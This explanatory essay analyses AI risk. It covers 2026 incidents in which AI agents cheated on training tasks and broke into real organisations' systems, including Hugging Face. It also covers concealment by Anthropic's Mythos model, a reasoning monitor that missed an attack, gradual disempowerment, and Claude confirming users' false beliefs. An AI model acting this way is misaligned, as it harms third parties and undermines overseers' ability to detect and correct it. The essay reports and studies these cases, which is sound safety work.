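The panel's default interpretation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who have long doubted that capable models must escape human control, hold a similar view. The Indian Express reports that the incidents led them to revise some assumptions. They concede that companies had fewer basic controls than they expected and that agents had become better at exploiting weak ones. But they do not think humans are losing control, because people could intervene and the agents were still working on assigned tasks and showed little sign of having lasting goals of their own.

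The missing monitoring and the ignored alert support this reading, but it explains less well why the agents attacked anything. Isolation would have kept them away from Hugging Face, but they would still have tried to cheat. The security researcher Joshua Saxe takes a middle position. He told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, but that the incident would look like an inflection point in retrospect.

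If security failed, the company is clearly responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be liable for harm their agents cause, even if it is unintended or happens during tests. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, argues that companies escape blame by calling an AI system autonomous after a spectacular failure and a mere tool after a mundane one. Samuel would probably have agreed with her about who should be held responsible for what a machine does.

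### A result of how OpenAI trained the models

OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. During training, one agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high reward. Such behaviour became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. This is good evidence that training encouraged the behaviour, but it doesn't show how much training contributed to the attack.

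A simple model shows why an agent trained this way rarely gives up. Suppose a passing result earns 1 point and anything else earns nothing. On an impossible task, cheating that works 5% of the time earns 0.05 points on average, while stopping honestly earns zero. Training will therefore favour cheating. OpenAI's remedy is to reward agents for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken. But a large reward for stopping would teach agents to abandon hard tasks that they could have solved. If trainers can't tell the two kinds of task apart, the reward has to satisfy:

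Chance that cheating works < reward for stopping < chance of solving a hard task honestly

If an agent has a 10% chance of solving a hard task, a reward of 0.07 would be enough. At a 3% chance, no reward works, so the company must either make cheating less likely to succeed or accept that agents will give up on some useful work.

### A warning of something worse

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Cotra, one of the independent investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". The concern is that a more capable system would hide its activity better, so people might not discover the next attack in time.

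John Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist who suspects that AI companies welcome such publicity, told Anadolu that the science-fiction scenario of AI rapidly becoming too intelligent to control has not happened. He added that OpenAI could benefit from regulation that gives the largest companies a central role in oversight.

Bruce Schneier replied that some people had first taken the Hugging Face incident for a marketing gimmick, but that this became hard to believe once other organisations reported similar behaviour. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute had seen Anthropic's Mythos model use fake accounts imitating real people during a test and then try to hide what it had done. Schneier's reply is a good answer to the charge of a publicity stunt, especially since Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI knew who was behind it. It doesn't refute Thickstun's point about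 control, because similar incidents at several companies show that the behaviour is common under test conditions, but not that it will grow into something humans can't stop.

Astral Codex Ten's early essay *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the economist Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. The July agents belong in the first group. The evidence best supports a combination of the first two readings, in which training made the agents likely to cheat and poor security let them break into another company to do it. How much worse future incidents could be depends on whether companies fix both problems faster than the models improve.

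### Anthropic's four incidents and a similar case at Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

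All four incidents happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that its targets were real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the scenario.

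At first, Anthropic mainly blamed the configuration, because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problem as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

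Unlike the agents at OpenAI, each Claude model acted alone, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. In the separate AI Security Institute case, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The Mythos 5 incident also exposes a weakness in OpenAI's favoured remedy. Anthropic ran the old transcripts through a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, but the monitor missed this case because it accepted the model's conclusion that nothing was real. Another new Anthropic monitor, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

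Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. One of its models had broken into another company's systems during a hacking test run by the firm Irregular, according to Anadolu.

### How much reassurance METR could give

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method behind the company's risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

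METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If so, the reassurance depends on models lacking capability, the one of the UN panel's three conditions that companies are working hardest to meet. It would then be of little use in judging later, more capable models. METR's conclusion still counts against the most alarming reading of the summer's incidents, because a model can be able to break into a company's servers but far from able to cause a catastrophe.

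### What companies would lose without such tests

If OpenAI and Anthropic had run no hacking tests, the break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's four sets of targets would not have happened, but the companies would have had to choose safeguards without knowing what their models could do. Safeguards that are too weak would help criminals, and overly strict ones would keep a useful tool from people who fix security flaws. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon, so defenders also benefit from learning early what such models can do.

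Anthropic stopped outside testers from running hacking tests on its unreleased models after the incidents, then let them resume at the end of August under new rules, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in every test where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. These measures take computing power and staff time, but they preserve most of the tests' value.

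Removing the 198 unsolved tasks would be an easier fix but a poor one, because some may be solvable, and the first model to solve one would show the kind of new ability the test is meant to detect. Impossible tasks can also be useful if the agents are properly isolated and someone is watching. Anthropic has deliberately added one to its tests, a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model will stop.

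## The argument that step-by-step delegation could end human control

The agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued a misaligned goal, and OpenAI could shut them down once it knew what they were doing. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their societies without any machine rebelling. Every AI system might do its assigned job, and everyone who handed work to one might have a good reason. The harm would come from millions of such decisions together. In outline, the argument is:

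1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent.
2. AI that can do most human work reduces that need.
3. Competition favours the firms and governments that delegate the most to AI.
4. When people lose influence over the economy, culture or the state, they find it harder to keep their influence over the other two.
5. People may eventually be unable to reverse the process.

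Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

### Why institutions need people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, but also simply because institutions can't run without them. An employer has to pay its workers, who then spend the money on things they want. According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them cooperative, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology tends to die out if it ruins the communities that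 believe in it, though this limit would weaken if AI systems could keep spreading the ideology.

The main historical evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income and depend less on taxes, so they can more easily ignore their citizens. This is only a tendency, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in many countries also keep their benefits after they stop working, partly because they vote. Both examples suggest that political rights can outlast economic usefulness, but neither is conclusive, because Norway and the countries that pay pensions still need working people for almost everything else.

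It is also uncertain how far AI will reduce the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it might do the new tasks too. When they wrote, national accounts showed little sign of such a change, as labour's share of US output had been stable for over a century. However, in a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and collapse only when few tasks are left for people. If that model is right, rising wages would be poor evidence that workers are safe.

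### Two firms, one with a human check

Suppose two firms of equal size sell the same service. One has a person check every important decision, which slows it down, and it grows 5% a year. The other lets AI decide and grows 10% a year.

| Years | Share of the two firms' business that a person checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 30 | 20% |
| 50 | 9% |

Most human oversight disappears even though neither firm changes its policy and nobody votes to remove oversight. This happens sooner if investors also move their money to the faster firm.

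One objection is that competition can reward reliability. Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes because it could not stop a faulty program. Suppose the delegating firm grows 10% in a good year, but in a bad year it also makes a mistake that halves its size, leaving it at 55% of where it started. If bad years come more often than about once every 15 years, the cautious firm grows faster in the long run.

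This is a good argument against hasty delegation, but it covers only losses to the firm itself, so a firm whose mistakes hurt outsiders can keep growing. It also weakens as AI improves, because bad years become rarer while the human check costs as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues are mostly concerned with AI that works well, which is where the objection is weakest.

Another objection is that delegating a task does not mean losing control of the result. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. An owner who lets AI set prices can still decide what the firm sells, or replace the AI. The argument holds only if people also hand over the higher-level decisions or stop understanding them well enough to intervene. Kulveit and colleagues expect this because they think AI will work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to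 follow. The possibility deserves to be taken seriously, but their reasoning doesn't show that owners would give up the highest-level decisions.

### How losses could spread and become permanent

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state might not correct a harmful economy, and public opinion might not correct a harmful state, because the connections between these systems don't inherently favour human interests. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to influence both laws and public attitudes.

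A remedy can also move the problem from the economy to politics. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People might live well, but they would depend on the government for money while it no longer needed their taxes, so it would have less reason to listen to them.

This shows only that losses can spread. Governments did eventually restrict tobacco, regulators extended circuit breakers after the flash crash, and court cases ended Robodebt. Such corrections are often slow, and they come from people such as judges, journalists and officials, whose work AI might also take over. These corrections are therefore better evidence about the present than about the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

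The claim that the loss of control would be permanent has the least evidence. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even brutal regimes needed people to run them and eventually collapsed if they could not support basic human needs. An automated state might not depend on people in this way. But no state has ever been able to do without people, so history offers no direct test of the claim.

The argument also assumes that AI will keep improving while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds this assumption throughout writing on gradual scenarios. Advanced AI needs chip factories, power stations and heavy investment, all of which need reasonably stable governments. If institutions decayed badly enough, AI progress might stall and interrupt the process before people lost all their influence, though a society in that condition would have other serious problems.

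Modest doubts about each step add up. If each of the five steps had a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the whole argument would have a 59% chance of being right. At 70% each, the chance would be 17%. These percentages are only illustrations, but even a 17% chance of permanently losing human control would be alarming.

### Owners, voters and AI delegates

People who own AI companies would still receive income and could vote at shareholder meetings. In reply, Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. The comparison is good evidence that wealth doesn't guarantee lasting power. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and many of them stayed rich, so the comparison supports relative disempowerment much better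 than absolute.

Voters could require human oversight of critical decisions, tax the income that AI generates, or forbid AI systems from owning assets. Kulveit and colleagues recommend considering all of these but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more economic value is lost by following a rule, the more a company gains by evading it. A country that restricts AI may also fall behind one that doesn't, and the most powerful economies could then be those where people have the least influence. Rules would therefore need international agreement, which is hard to get when each country gains by staying out.

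AI might help defend human interests if every person had a capable, loyal AI delegate to follow complicated legislation, negotiate and warn of trouble. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates among their proposed remedies. But they say that aligning each AI with its designer's intentions is not enough, because a perfectly obedient AI at a company helps that company compete. Delegates would probably help most where people lack time or expertise, and less if people had nothing left to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the loss of human control.

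### What 1.5 million conversations show

Nobody has measured gradual disempowerment across a society. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied the narrower question of whether conversations with an AI assistant make people's beliefs, judgements or actions less their own. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and two work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant.

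They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, because someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still use GPS to go where they want.

The researchers analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to disempower the user. It also looked for signs that the user had been disempowered, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of conversations.

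| What the model found | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that actions had departed from the user's values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

In some cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that a conspiracy was persecuting them. In others, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then complained that the words were not their own. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development.

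Even low rates can affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. But rates this low are sensitive to classification errors. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but this counts a conversation as a match even if the model rated it "severe" and a person rated it "moderate". The model likely misses some cases too, since many people who regret following advice never return to the chat to say so. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, and they warn against treating any of the rates as precise.

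They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, but the cause is unclear, partly because the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users rated these conversations more positively than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, though not when they had acted against their own values. A company that trained its models only to please users could therefore make the problem worse. However, in a separate test with artificial prompts, one of Anthropic's models of user preferences neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged answers with disempowerment potential.

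The study provides little evidence about whole societies because it covers one company's product, and the rates in the table come from a single week. It also doesn't follow people from one conversation to the next or compare them with people who took advice from a friend or a horoscope. More importantly, Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whether institutions need people. Citizens could have a great deal of power or none, whether or not their beliefs are accurate. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. That is possible, but the study did not test it.

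### The lives that delay could cost

Slowing delegation to reduce any danger would also delay better medicine, and people would die while they waited. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning about the dangers of superintelligence, makes this case about it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He compares developing it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 62 million people die each year, and superintelligence might cure disease and reverse ageing.

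His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching it then raises life expectancy if:

(1 − chance of disaster) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any chance of disaster below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

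Few people must choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Each year of waiting makes disaster less likely, but some people die who could have lived for centuries. Rearranging his formula gives the point at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

Launch once risk ≤ (d − s) ÷ (d + r)

Here d is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), s is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The table shows the formula's results for two starting risks.

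| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is at most | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress. When research is very fast, the risk soon becomes low, and when it is very slow, more people die because of the wait than are saved by it.

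Bostrom adds several complications, such as caring less about the distant future or valuing the 1,000th year of life less than the 50th. These usually lengthen the wait without overturning the result. He also argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch. He thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built the system but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the system itself. Such a pause would often last months or a few years.

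He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, drive the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent. He does not base a policy recommendation on the models alone.

### Replies to Bostrom

Häggström's first objection in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that this matters enormously. Bostrom acknowledges the restriction and leaves the wider question for later work. Häggström thinks this is not enough, since policymakers may act on Bostrom's paper before the later work exists.

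Häggström also doubts that most people have the preferences assumed in the model. He expects that an average person would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed by AI within a few years in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. This is only a guess, since he cites no survey. However, Bostrom concedes that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years. Häggström also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. This objection applies even if Bostrom's numbers are right, just as a surgeon needs a patient's permission for an operation that would probably help.

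The death rate of 1/40 also makes short delays look more harmful than they are. It means that 2.5% of people die each year, but 62 million deaths among roughly 8 billion people is about 0.8%, because most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. With the real rate, and risk falling by 10% a year, the formula gives about 6%, not 19%, as the risk at which to stop waiting. This limit would rise somewhat during a long wait as today's population aged. Bostrom's main point still holds, since delay still leads to deaths, but the case for accepting a large risk becomes much weaker.

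His model also treats disaster as a single event at launch. Testing during a pause might reveal a system that would attack people, but not gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every system passed its tests. Preventing that might mean limiting delegation for decades, which could lead to far more deaths than a short pause would.

People would give up less by limiting what they delegate to AI if they could still have the medical benefits. Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing, developed with less advanced or more specialised AI, could justify launching superintelligence considerably later. He doubts that these treatments would arrive quickly, partly because they would need long clinical trials. But trials would presumably also delay cures discovered by a superintelligence, unless governments waived the trials.

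### Slow institutions and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider advanced AI transformative and potentially of broad benefit. But they think bottlenecks of this kind, which depend on the speed of human and organisational change, will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They reject the view, which they attribute to many AI chief executives, that superintelligence will remove these bottlenecks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI is not a separate species but resembles electricity and the internet, which also changed the world.

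If they are right, Bostrom's 1,400-year lives would arrive slowly even after a successful launch, so fewer lives would be lost to each year of delay than his model implies. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe would also take longer, giving people more time to notice it. But slowness alone would not stop it, because a hospital or ministry could still hand over its decisions gradually over 30 years. Some of the bottlenecks are also human checks that firms have a competitive incentive to remove.

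Kapoor and colleagues value institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform. They also regard alignment as only one of many defences and call resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected. The pause that halted the E-Mini's fall in 2010 is an example of resilience, because it worked without anyone knowing which program was at fault.

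Resilience suits sudden failures because it doesn't require anyone to predict them. It is harder to apply to a slow loss of influence, because there is no moment when an alarm should sound. One way would be to preserve the means of recovery, for example by keeping enough trained people to run a benefits office or a court if the AI had to be withdrawn. That would cost money every year and might look wasteful while the AI worked.

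### The evidence dilemma

Governments could choose more easily if they knew whether gradual disempowerment was happening. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, warns that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Acting early is also risky, so this problem is often called the evidence dilemma. An early rule may target the wrong danger or block a system that would have saved lives, and Bostrom's list of failed pauses includes several examples.

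A simple comparison includes both risks. Suppose that waiting for better evidence saves the cost of a needless rule, but also makes it more likely that action will come too late. Then acting early is better if:

p × (chance that waiting fails − chance that the early rule fails) × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the danger is real, H is the harm it would do, and C is the loss from a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. In an invented example, p is 10%, H is 100 and C is 1. If waiting would fail to prevent the harm 40% of the time and an early rule would fail 20% of the time, acting early prevents an expected harm of 2, with an expected loss of 0.9. If the early rule is badly designed and would fail 35% of the time, it prevents an expected harm of only 0.5, which is less than the expected loss, so waiting is better.

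Early action can make sense even if the danger is unlikely, but the early rule has to work noticeably better than a late one. This is why the claim that gradual disempowerment would be permanent matters so much. If people could reverse it after noticing it, late action would usually succeed and there would be little reason to hurry. A rule that is easy to repeal has a lower C, although rules meant to be temporary can last.

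Governments can reduce the dilemma by collecting evidence before they restrict anything. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of economic output. For culture and politics, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content people still create and how complex legislation has become. Collecting these statistics would cost little compared with a pause and would not deny anyone a useful system.

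The statistics would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows at what level people would lose the ability to recover their influence. The owners of a company in which AI makes 80% of decisions might still have firm control of it, or they might have none. Organisations could test this by occasionally trying to reverse an important AI decision, or to run a department without AI for a week, and recording whether they succeed.
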